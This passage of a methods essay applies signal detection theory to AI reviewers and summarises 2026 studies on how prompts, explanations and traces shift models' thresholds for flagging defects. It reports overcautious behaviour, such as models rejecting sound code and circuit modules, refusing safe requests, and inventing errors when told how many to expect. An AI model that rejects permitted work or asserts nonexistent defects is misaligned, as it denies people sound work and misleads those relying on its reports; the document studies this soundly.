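Let *p* now be the prevalence, $C_m$ the cost of a miss and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Flagging a particular contract is worthwhile if the probability that it is defective, times $C_m$, exceeds the probability that it is sound, times $C_f$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is defective are the odds before the review, $p/(1-p)$, times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common this amount of evidence is among defective contracts than among sound ones. The reviewer should therefore flag when

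$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \beta = \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_f}{C_m}.$$

If the two bell curves have the same spread, the best criterion is $c = \ln(\beta)/d'$, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose 5% of contracts contain a conflict, a missed conflict costs $4,000 on average, and a false alarm costs $100 of a lawyer's time. Then β is 19 × 100/4,000, or 0.475, so the reviewer should flag a contract even if the evidence in it is twice as common among sound contracts as among defective ones. For a reviewer with the same discrimination as A and B, the best *c* is −0.41, which gives a detection rate of 91% and a false-positive rate of 31%. The table compares the costs for 1,000 contracts, 50 of them defective, and shows how they change if a miss costs only $1,000.

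| Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs $4,000 | Cost if a miss costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 95 | $69,500 | $24,500 |
| B | 7.5 | 209 | $50,900 | $28,400 |
| A or B with c = −0.41 | 4.7 | 296 | $48,400 | $34,300 |
| C | 7.5 | 95 | $39,500 | $17,000 |

If misses are serious, B is better than A and an even lower threshold is better still. If they are less serious, β is 1.9 and the best *c* is about 0.36, almost exactly A's value. B becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm at 5% prevalence, or just over 3 times as bad at 20% prevalence.

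C costs less than the others in both columns, and at its own best threshold it would cost only about $33,000 in the first column. Changing the threshold is usually easier than improving discrimination, but it only trades one kind of error for the other.

Metz recommends comparing two curves in this way when they cross. The slope of a curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the costs and the prevalence determine which point on each curve to use. Metz notes that researchers rarely do this because the costs are hard to agree on. A firm that reviews its own contracts may find agreement easier, since it bears most of those costs.

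### If one group varies more than the other

The claim that A and B discriminate equally well depends on the assumption that sound and defective documents vary equally in how much evidence they produce. That assumption seems doubtful in document review, because a set of planted defects may include both glaring contradictions and very subtle ones, so the evidence could easily vary more among defective documents than among sound ones.

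One detection rate and one false-positive rate aren't enough to test the assumption of equal spread. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that the test requires graded answers, such as confidence scores. Testers calculate z(H) and z(F) at each cutoff and plot z(H) against z(F). If the evidence follows a bell curve for both sound and defective documents, the points form a straight line. Its slope *s* is the standard deviation for sound documents divided by that for defective ones, so equal spread gives a slope of 1.

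If the slope were 0.6, B would be the better reviewer, even though both have a d' of 1.81 at their current thresholds. If B then raised its threshold until it flagged only 10% of sound contracts, it would still detect 77% of the defective ones, compared with A's 70%.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses a measure of discrimination that allows for unequal spread:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\bigl[z(H) - s\,z(F)\bigr].$$

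With a slope of 0.6, it is 1.57 for A and 1.82 for B. With a slope of 1, it equals d'.

A slope of 0.6 is realistic for at least some language models. Cacioli fitted curves to 168,000 answers from three small models (two versions of Llama 3 8B and one of Mistral 7B). The "signal" was a correct answer, and the evidence was the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. Each model answered two sets of questions at seven temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions. At a temperature of 1 it ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, whereas memory experiments with people typically give about 0.8. For the two models trained to follow instructions, the distributions of evidence also differed somewhat from bell curves.

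This result comes from models' confidence in their own answers, so document review may well give a different slope. Still, it is a good reason to check for equal spread rather than assume it. If two reviewers have similar d' but very different false-positive rates, their ranking could reverse once testers measure the slope.

### Rates of 0% and 100%

z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so a reviewer that finds every defect or flags no controls has no calculable d'. Researchers often use the *log-linear correction*, which adds half a flag to each count of flags and one document to each total:

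$$H = \frac{\text{hits} + 0.5}{\text{defective documents} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{false positives} + 0.5}{\text{controls} + 1}.$$

It is best to apply this correction to every reviewer in a comparison, even those without extreme rates, so that all are treated the same. Here are the corrected results for the four models in the study of rigged backtests, using code and the prompt that said sound backtests are common.

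| Model | Rigged backtests detected (of 48) | Sound backtests flagged (of 48) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48 | 0 | 4.64 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42 | 0 | 3.43 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48 | 8 | 3.26 | −0.69 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 38 | 1.53 | −1.56 |

At least on these data, Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini have almost the same d' but opposite criteria, so the choice between them depends mostly on whether missed defects or false positives do more harm.

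DeepSeek's d' of 4.64 is the highest value a reviewer can get with 48 documents of each kind, so it isn't really a measurement of DeepSeek's ability. A perfect score gives a d' of 3.4 with 10 documents of each kind and 6.2 with 500, so two reviewers with perfect scores can have very different values just because their tests differed in size.

When a reviewer detects every defect, a change of threshold can also look like a change in discrimination. When the prompt gave DeepSeek the list of flaws but did not add that sound backtests are common, it detected all 48 rigged versions and flagged 10 sound ones, for a corrected d' of 3.11. Adding that remark seems to have raised d' to 4.64. But if DeepSeek's true d' was 5 with both prompts and the remark only made it stricter, lowering its false-positive rate from 21% to 1% would have made it miss about one more rigged backtest in 260. A test with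 48 rigged backtests would probably not show that. To tell which explanation is right, testers would need harder defects that the reviewer sometimes misses.

### Several flags in one document

The theory so far treats each document as one yes-or-no decision. But an AI reviewer may compare dozens of pairs of clauses and flag several, and each comparison could produce a false alarm. If a reviewer wrongly flags 0.5% of pairs, independently of each other, it will flag 22% of sound contracts with 50 pairs and 39% of those with 100. If it detects 85% of defective contracts at both lengths, its d' falls from 1.81 to 1.31, although it judges each pair equally well. A d' for whole documents therefore applies only to documents of about the same length.

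Radiologists have a similar problem, since an X-ray can show several tumours or none. *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis* (Chakraborty, 2013) describes the *free-response* method, in which the radiologist marks every suspicious region and rates their confidence in each mark. Researchers count a mark as correct only if it is close enough to a real abnormality. The name comes from a 1961 hearing experiment by Egan, Greenberg and Schulman. According to Chakraborty's online text *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone, without knowing how many tones there would be or when.

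For each confidence cutoff, Chakraborty calculates the share of all abnormalities that the radiologist marked and the average number of false marks per image, counting both normal and diseased images. The free-response (FROC) curve plots the first number against the second.

The same method works for contracts if the reviewer gives each flag a confidence rating. In the earlier example of 40 contracts, the reviewer found 18 of the 20 planted conflicts and raised 12 false flags. This gives one point, at 90% of conflicts found and 0.3 false flags per contract. If testers count only flags with a confidence above 0.8, 15 correct and 4 false flags might remain, which gives a second point at 75% and 0.1. A flag would be "close enough" if the reviewer named both clauses and explained why they conflict. Chakraborty advises against a rigid rule for closeness in medicine and suggests asking an independent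 radiologist about doubtful marks.

The horizontal axis of this curve has no upper limit, because a reviewer can raise any number of false flags. In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty therefore rejects the area under the curve as a measure of performance. Testers also can't know how far the curve would continue if the reviewer flagged more readily, because they can count the real conflicts the reviewer didn't flag but not the false ones it considered and rejected.

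An alternative version, the AFROC curve, plots the share of defects found against the share of sound images with at least one false mark, instead of against false marks per image. For contracts, this is the share of controls flagged, so the scale ends at 100%. Metz adds that the change reduces the effect of radiologists sometimes stopping after they have found a few things. AI reviewers may also stop early. In the FLAWS benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro typically stopped after four passages, although it could have named ten.

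Testers can also return to one score per document by using the confidence of its highest-rated flag, which lets them draw an ordinary detection curve. But this method credits a reviewer for flagging the wrong clauses in a defective contract. Chakraborty points out that, for the same reason, it makes experts harder to tell from non-experts.

Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, fit smooth versions of these curves and calculate their margins of error. They assume that the marks on an image are independent of each other. Other statisticians have called this assumption hard to justify, but Sun and colleagues reply that it is more plausible for a computer program than for a person, because a program's result at one location is unlikely to affect its results elsewhere. In their simulations, the method worked well even when the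 marks were mildly dependent.

That reply fits image software better than it fits language models. A language model writes its report one piece at a time, and what it has already written can influence what comes next. If it misreads a definition on page 2, it may raise five false flags that all depend on that definition. Testers who use these methods for AI reviewers should probably treat the whole document as the unit when they calculate margins of error.

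### Fitting the theory to language models

Several 2026 studies use signal detection theory to find out what changes when a model starts to answer "yes" more often. None is about document review, but they deal with the same question.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested how 13 models respond to safe and unsafe requests. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They kept the requests the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a request. They used eight kinds of prompt, such as ones that told the model to refuse harmful requests or to answer directly where possible. Each kind had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a rule for doubtful cases.

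| System prompt | Average d' | Average c |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.51 |
| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Explicit, with a rule for doubtful cases | 2.41 | 0.36 |

The criterion, *c*, fell at each step, while the differences in d' were not statistically significant. A model with the average values would go from refusing 75% of unsafe requests to 80%, and from 4.6% of safe ones to 5.8%. Someone who looked only at the unsafe requests might conclude that the clearer prompt had made the model better at recognising danger. The kind of prompt also affected *c* more than d', and all 13 models refused more readily when told to refuse than when told to answer.

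The finding has some weak points. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal spread and did not test it. Llama 3.1 8B, an older, small model, classified responses as refusals or not. In a check of 105 responses from the three strongest models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), the final labels matched a human rater's only 69% of the time. Each of these three models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests used for this analysis. With 15 requests of each kind, the log-linear correction would limit d' to about 3.7 even for a perfect model.

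Prompts can also change discrimination. With the open prompt, DeepSeek's corrected d' on backtest code was −0.87, because it flagged more sound versions than rigged ones. The list of possible flaws raised it to 3.11, probably because the list specified what to look for, while most of the safety prompts specified how to respond. Cacioli also tried prompts that encouraged bold or cautious answers, but they did not shift the criterion consistently. The cautious prompt changed it only slightly and reduced discrimination.

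Temperature does not work as a simple threshold either. Cacioli predicted that it would change only the criterion, but a higher temperature also increased the separation between correct and incorrect answers. This was not because the models knew more, since they gave fewer correct answers at high temperatures. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so each setting in effect tests the model on a different set of answers.

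In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to act. On an existing test of when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while Phi used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

Dong and colleagues then built a test in which a fixed rule scores how strong the case for acting is. A typical question asks whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Asking the same question about a dangerously humid room tests the same knowledge but reverses the answer, so the two questions work much like a matched pair. The score is positive if the device would bring the room closer to normal and negative if it would make things worse.

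Dong and colleagues tested 44 models and could estimate the criterion well for 21 of those that answered without step-by-step reasoning. In these 21, the rate of "yes" answers jumped where the score was near zero, significantly so in 19 of them, and was roughly level on either side. None of the 21 answered "yes" reliably more often to a very helpful action than to a slightly helpful one. This doesn't refute the theory, because a model's internal evidence need not follow the researchers' score. But it suggests that testers can't assume a bigger planted error gives a reviewer more evidence. A total that is off by $10,000 may give a model no more evidence of an error than one that is off by $100.

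Dong and colleagues also found that the criterion can move without a significant change in discrimination. They shifted it by adjusting a model's internal activity while it ran, a technique called activation steering. With steering, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters used the tool in 55% of cases on the tool-use test, up from 37%, and *c* fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points.

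A criterion from one test may not apply to another. Dong and colleagues point out that *c* depends on the mix of examples. A model's criterion on their test did not consistently predict its criterion on others. In document review, easier controls would move the midpoint between the control and defective documents, so *c* would change even if the reviewer's threshold stayed the same.

The wording of the question can also affect a reviewer's answers. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models both whether using the tool was wise and whether it was a mistake, so that "no" sometimes meant acting. For four of the models, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward answering "no". Testers of AI reviewers could similarly ask in some sessions whether a contract contradicts itself and in others whether it is consistent. A reviewer that answers "yes" to both questions about the same contract is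 biased toward "yes", and its *c* from either question alone would be misleading.

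## What makes reviewers assert defects that are not there

A reviewer may invent a defect because it misunderstands the document or because it objects on very little evidence. Several experiments from 2026 help separate these causes by keeping the documents the same and changing the model, the prompt or the accompanying information. Most include both defective documents and controls, so readers can convert their results into d' and *c*.

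### Twelve reviewers of hardware modules

Yasir Mahmud built *RTLReviewBench* to test whether language models can review hardware designs without running them. Engineers describe digital circuits as modules in languages such as Verilog, and normally check each module by simulating it. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules. Both modules in a pair have the same written specification, but one passes its simulation test and the other fails. A language model wrote the faulty module in 97 pairs, and engineers planted the fault by hand in the other 17. The reviewer saw the specification and one module, then either answered "correct" or "buggy" with a short reason, or abstained.

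Mahmud tested 12 models in November 2026. Eleven of them missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false-positive rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Together, the 12 models rejected sound modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. The last two columns apply the log-linear correction to the published counts.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules missed (of 114) | Sound modules rejected (of 114) | d' | c |
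|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 3 | 2 | 3.89 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.78 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 3.81 | −0.32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 3.73 | −0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 3.06 | −0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 3.05 | −0.50 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 2.87 | −0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 2.31 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 2.05 | −0.74 |
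| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 1.79 | −0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 1.80 | −1.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 0.85 | −0.20 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has almost the same d' as Claude Haiku 5.5, so its extra false positives seem to come from a lower threshold for rejecting a module. GPT-5.4 missed as many faults as Haiku but rejected 33 sound modules, compared with Haiku's 2, which suggests that it is worse at telling faulty modules from sound ones. GPT-4.1 had both problems. The d' values are rough for models that missed very few faults, and one more miss would lower Flash's by 0.4.

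GPT-4.1 could tell the modules apart somewhat better than its separate verdicts suggest. When it judged the modules separately, it was right about both in only 40% of pairs. When Mahmud showed it both together and asked which was sound, it chose correctly in both orders for 62% of pairs.

The modules are short, from 6 to 134 lines, and most come from a public benchmark that the models may have seen in training. The longer designs had the most false rejections, so a test on complete chips could well produce more.

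### Reasons for rejecting sound work

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes. Some reviewers misapplied a rule of Verilog. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a sound multiplier, with a stated confidence of 0.98, on the grounds that one step would cut a number to four bits. Verilog gives that step the eight-bit width of its destination, so the circuit loses no bits. Other reviewers invented requirements that were not in the specification, such as a particular delay or way of resetting the circuit. Others objected to permitted stylistic choices, such as constructs allowed in SystemVerilog, the newer version of Verilog.

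Of GPT-4.1 mini's 61 false rejections, 27 concerned number widths and similar technical rules, 22 timing or reset conventions, and 9 legal style or related points. In the other 3, the model contradicted its own verdict. A written list of accepted conventions might prevent many of the objections about resets and style, but it would not help a reviewer that has the width rule wrong.

Models make the same kinds of mistake when they review ordinary software. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted the reasons that five models gave in 4,190 wrong rejections of Python programs. In 48% of cases the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would expose it. In 14% it added a requirement, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "at most"), and in 12% it misread the specification. The models rarely complained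 about style or speed.

Missing context also causes false positives in larger programs. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) attributes 63% of 5,896 false positives from security tools to misclassified points in the program and 15% to a truncated view of how functions call each other. A contract reviewer similarly lacks context if it receives clause 17 without the opening words of clause 9, and changing its threshold will not supply the missing words.

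### Wrong labels and easier bugs

Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed six after an audit. The supposedly faulty modules in these six pairs had no real logic error and failed only because of how the simulator worked. Three included an explicit delay, so the right output arrived after the simulator had checked for it. The other three differed from the reference only at the very start of the simulation. Reviewers that accepted these modules were right, but the original labels counted each acceptance as a missed bug. The six pairs produced 59 of the 118 apparent misses in the full set. Including them raised Claude Haiku 5.5's miss rate from 3.5% to 8.3%.

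The wrong labels also made most reviewers appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs written by a specially trained code generator. Once Mahmud removed the three modules with delays, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of that generator's bugs.

At least one control is still faulty. A table in its specification requires an output of 1 for a certain input, but the reference module gives 0. The simulation test does not catch this, but all 12 models rejected the module because of it. It was one of only two "sound" modules that Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected, so one of that model's two apparent false positives was correct.

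For 42 designs, Mahmud could also compare real bugs with synthetic ones, which a program made by changing a single operator or value in the sound module. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 synthetic ones, and they rejected about the same share of sound modules in both cases (22% and 21%). These rates give a d' of roughly 2.4 with the real bugs and 2.9 with the synthetic ones. A test with synthetic bugs would therefore overstate how well the models distinguish defective modules from sound ones, while leaving the false-positive rate almost unchanged.

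### The reason before the verdict

In the main test, the reviewer gave its verdict before its reason, and the reason sometimes ended up contradicting the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, called a module correct, worked through its logic, and then wrote, "The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy." Mahmud found 15 such answers. When the reviewer gave its reason first, all 15 verdicts were right.

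A reviewer that gives its verdict first cannot use the explanation that follows to reach it. Mahmud's alternative prompt asked for the explanation first and also told the reviewer to trace signals, operators and timing step by step. To separate the effects of these two changes, Mahmud tested all four combinations on the three models that had improved most. Each cell shows the share of sound modules rejected, with d' in brackets.

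| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 58.8% (1.80) | 53.5% (1.79) | 38.6% (2.05) |
| Verdict first, with tracing | 61.4% (1.47) | 58.8% (1.54) | 34.2% (2.42) |
| Reason first | 33.3% (1.66) | 23.7% (1.81) | 27.2% (2.48) |
| Reason first, with tracing | 19.3% (2.19) | 18.4% (1.95) | 15.8% (2.75) |

Changing only the order raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, while adding only the tracing instruction lowered it by 1. Mahmud concludes that order matters more than the instruction, which is right for accuracy. But when only the order changed, the two GPT-4.1 models did not improve on d', which measures how well they tell sound modules from faulty ones. They rejected far fewer sound modules mostly because they had become less ready to object to modules of either kind.

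The prompt combining both changes improved Gemma's discrimination. Gemma rejected fewer than half as many sound modules as before and still missed only 4 faulty ones. GPT-4.1's d' also rose, from 1.80 to 2.19, but with 114 pairs a difference of that size could be chance. Its misses rose from 2 to 10, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 3 to 16. Llama 3.3 70B rejected fewer sound modules with the combined prompt (29% instead of 41%) but missed more faulty ones (36% instead of 26%), so its d' hardly changed.

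Making a model less ready to flag faults can still be useful. If 5% of modules are faulty, GPT-4.1 mini with the combined prompt would miss about 6 more faulty modules and reject about 333 fewer sound ones per 1,000 modules reviewed. The combined prompt would be better unless a missed fault does more than about 58 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The models that already reason at length before answering changed little, presumably because they had done much of their reasoning before writing a verdict in either format.

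Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict did not help. When Mahmud drew five answers per module from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4, with some randomness in the choice of words, accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. Of the 228 modules, GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong verdict all five times on 28 and split its votes on only 16. Voting removes occasional slips, but not errors that a model repeats because it has a rule of Verilog wrong. When Mahmud chose three models from different companies on one part of the data and tested them on another, their vote reached 97.4% accuracy, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5 alone.

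### Real faults and invented ones

Mahmud had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether the explanations for all 1,309 correct flags identified the real fault. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements, and a person checked the 50 explanations labelled as false claims and agreed with 48 of those labels. In total, 94% of the explanations identified the real fault. The judges tended to favour explanations by models from their own company, Sonnet by up to 9 points.

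GPT-4.1's results are the most surprising. It rejected 59% of sound modules, but 103 of its 112 correct flags identified the real fault. That count may be somewhat high because the judges accepted partial explanations, but GPT-4.1 clearly was not flagging blindly. It usually found the fault in a defective module, but it also often found something to object to in a sound one. Signal detection theory fits such a reviewer only roughly, because it places both kinds of objection on a single scale of evidence.

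Other flags were right by luck. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 84 of the faulty modules but correctly explained only 47. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with the wrong kind of reset, but they objected to a legal construct and never mentioned the reset. Such cases seem to be much more common with security flaws in software. In *Beyond True or False*, Llama 3.1 8B, given a basic prompt, flagged over 80% of flawed programs but gave sound reasoning for fewer than 10%.

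### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen collected more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program, and tested five models with three prompts. In the first, they asked only whether the program met its requirement. In the second, they asked for that verdict followed by an explanation, and in the third, for the verdict followed by an explanation and a corrected program.

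They call a rejected correct program a *false negative* and an accepted buggy program a *false positive*, because for them "positive" means that the program meets its requirement. Document review usually uses these terms the other way round, so their "false-negative rate" is an AI reviewer's false-positive rate, and their "false-positive rate" is its miss rate.

The table shows their results for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The d' and *c* columns compare the first prompt with the third, using the log-linear correction.

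| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.55 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.55 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 2.00 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 0.76 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.26 |
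| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 1.83 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.80 |

When they also had to supply a fix, all five models rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones. GPT-4o went from accepting 4 of the 164 buggy programs to accepting none, but it rejected 120 correct ones instead of 43. The criterion, or threshold for reporting a defect, fell for every model, while d', which measures how well a model tells buggy programs from correct ones, rose for some and fell for others. GPT-4o's d' seems to have dropped, but its perfect detection rate makes the drop uncertain. Overall, asking for a fix made the models more likely to reject programs without making them better reviewers.

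Requiring only an explanation had a less consistent effect. Gemini and Mistral rejected slightly fewer correct programs when they had to explain their verdicts, but Mistral also accepted more than twice as many buggy ones.

The wording of the third prompt may be partly responsible. It asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was "no", which may have implied that a good answer contains a repair. Jin and Chen also found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's verdict and explanation contradicted each other. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation then defended.

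### Testing the proposed fix

A computer can run a proposed fix but not an explanation, and Jin and Chen used this advantage in a filter. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the specification.

- If both versions pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "correct".
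- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix did damage, and the filter again changes the verdict.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

Averaged over the five models, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP (a larger set of simple tasks), and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs (a set of 40 algorithms). The share of buggy programs accepted never rose by more than 2.5 points, and for Gemini it fell on two of the sets. The filter acts only on rejections, so it can't have caused that fall, and the results must include some variation between runs.

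The combined system distinguishes correct programs from defective ones better, but mostly because of the tests. They include the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who has a good set of tests can run them on the original program without using a language model first. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit for teams that would have to write new tests. The remaining rejections of correct programs suggest that the extra tests were sometimes wrong, since a correct program should pass the benchmark's tests.

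Most documents can't be run, but the same idea could work for some of them. If a reviewer claims that clauses 9 and 17 conflict and proposes new wording, a second reader could check whether the new wording would change the outcome of any actual dispute. If it wouldn't, the flag was probably unfounded.

### Information shown with the document

An AI reviewer may also receive an account of how the work was done. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested how such an account, which they call a procedural trace, affects the reviewer's verdict. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant for a request with several conditions, such as a low price and good service. One version of the recommendation met every condition, and the other broke exactly one. The reviewer also saw excerpts from customer reviews, which always included one that revealed the broken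 condition.

The recommendation came with no trace, a short trace, a detailed trace that went through each condition, or a detailed trace that also included a claim to have double-checked the condition in question. Five models gave 4,551 usable verdicts. The table pools their verdicts from the half of the experiment in which the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described.

| Trace | Flawed recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | d' | c |
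|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with false claim of a check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The claim that a check had been done was false only for flawed recommendations. A confident account of careful work made these reviewers more suspicious rather than more trusting. The effect was largest for Qwen3-Next 80B, whose rejection rate for sound recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed much less. The criterion moved considerably and d' did not fall, but the reviewers detected nearly every flaw, so the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement in discrimination.

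The false rejections were partly due to how the evidence was presented. In about 60% of them, the stated reason was that an excerpt did not make clear which restaurant it described. When Chen and colleagues added the restaurant's name to each excerpt, this objection disappeared, and the share of sound recommendations that Qwen rejected with the longest trace fell from 96% to 65%. With names and no trace, the share was 25%, so the trace kept much of its effect. About half of the remaining false rejections treated a condition as failed when the excerpts simply did not confirm it. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify false rejections, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 for them and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

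Accompanying text can also make a reviewer more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images. When a plain, plausible explanation was added, the models rejected 30% of wrong answers instead of 42%, and 13% of right answers instead of 23%. Their average ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. An explanation taken from a different question instead raised false rejections by 31 points.

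In both experiments, the text mainly shifted the threshold, but in opposite directions. One likely reason is that the restaurant reviewers could check the trace against a few written excerpts and were told to do so. The image judges had to check the explanation against a picture, and they judged pictures poorly even without an explanation. A detailed claim may lead reviewers to object when they can check it and to accept it when they can't.

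Telling a reviewer how many errors to expect can lead it to invent some. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 passages by learners of English and stated a number of grammatical errors that was either two too high or two too low. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, which was 4 above the lower one. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed. In one passage, GPT-4o found a single error when asked neutrally. When told there were six, it repeated that one and added five that did not exist, including four supposedly misplaced spaces. Yang did not include error-free passages, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate, but it is a good reason to leave expected counts out of a prompt. It also fits the backtest results, in which saying that sound examples are common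 had the opposite effect.

### Why the studies disagree about asking for reasons

Mahmud found that asking models for reasons can reduce false rejections, while Jin and Chen found that it often increases them. The most obvious difference is that Jin and Chen's models gave the verdict first, so the explanation could not inform it. When Mahmud's models had to trace the logic after the verdict, false rejections also rose slightly for both GPT-4.1 models but fell for Gemma.

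An earlier study by the same pair supports this explanation. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict and did not ask for a fix. These prompts led to fewer false rejections than a bare request for a verdict in 14 of 18 comparisons. With one of them, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs, up from 52% with the bare request. But the study used only correct programs, so it can't show whether the models judged better or just approved more programs.

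The baseline prompts also differ. Mahmud's already asked for a short reason after the verdict, much like Jin and Chen's second prompt, so Mahmud compared two ways of giving a reason, while Jin and Chen compared giving a reason with giving none. Small differences in wording or model version may matter too. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 48% of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26% in the 2026 one.

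The order of verdict and justification matters more for some tasks than for others. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), three small models checked factual claims, and putting the justification first changed their accuracy by only −1.5 to +2.8 points. In both orders, one of the models settled on its verdict long before it had finished the justification, perhaps because the task was simple. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports the best accuracy with the verdict first in five of eight settings. Its judges assessed open-ended answers, where step-by-step checking may help less than it does with a circuit that has a definite right output.

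Mahmud varied the order but never asked for a fix, and Jin and Chen's 2026 study varied the request for a fix but not the order. An experiment that varied both on the same matched pairs would show whether a reviewer that reasons first can propose fixes without rejecting sound work more often.

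## How much a small set of controls can show

Such an experiment would need many matched pairs. Most of the control sets described so far contain a few dozen documents, of which a good reviewer may flag only one or two, or none. A count that small is consistent with a wide range of underlying false-positive rates, meaning the share the reviewer would flag in an unlimited number of similar documents.

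### No false positives in 24 controls

If a reviewer reads 24 unrelated controls and flags none, its measured false-positive rate is 0%. But a reviewer that wrongly flags 5% of sound documents would still have a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of flagging none of the 24, and one that wrongly flags 10% would have an 8% chance.

The *exact interval*, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, extends up to the rate at which so good a result would have a chance of only 2.5%. For 24 controls that means solving

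$$(1-f)^{24} = 0.025,$$

which gives a true rate *f* of 14.2%. Zero false positives in 24 controls is therefore compatible with a reviewer that flags one sound document in seven.

The *rule of three* gives a quicker estimate when testers want only an upper limit. They can put the whole 5% on that side and solve (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *f* the logarithm of 1 − *f* is about −*f*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided that *n* is above 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, and the same caution applies to a zero from keyed scoring.

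| Controls, none flagged | Rule of three | Exact upper limit | Wilson upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12.5% | 14.2% | 13.8% |
| 48 | 6.3% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
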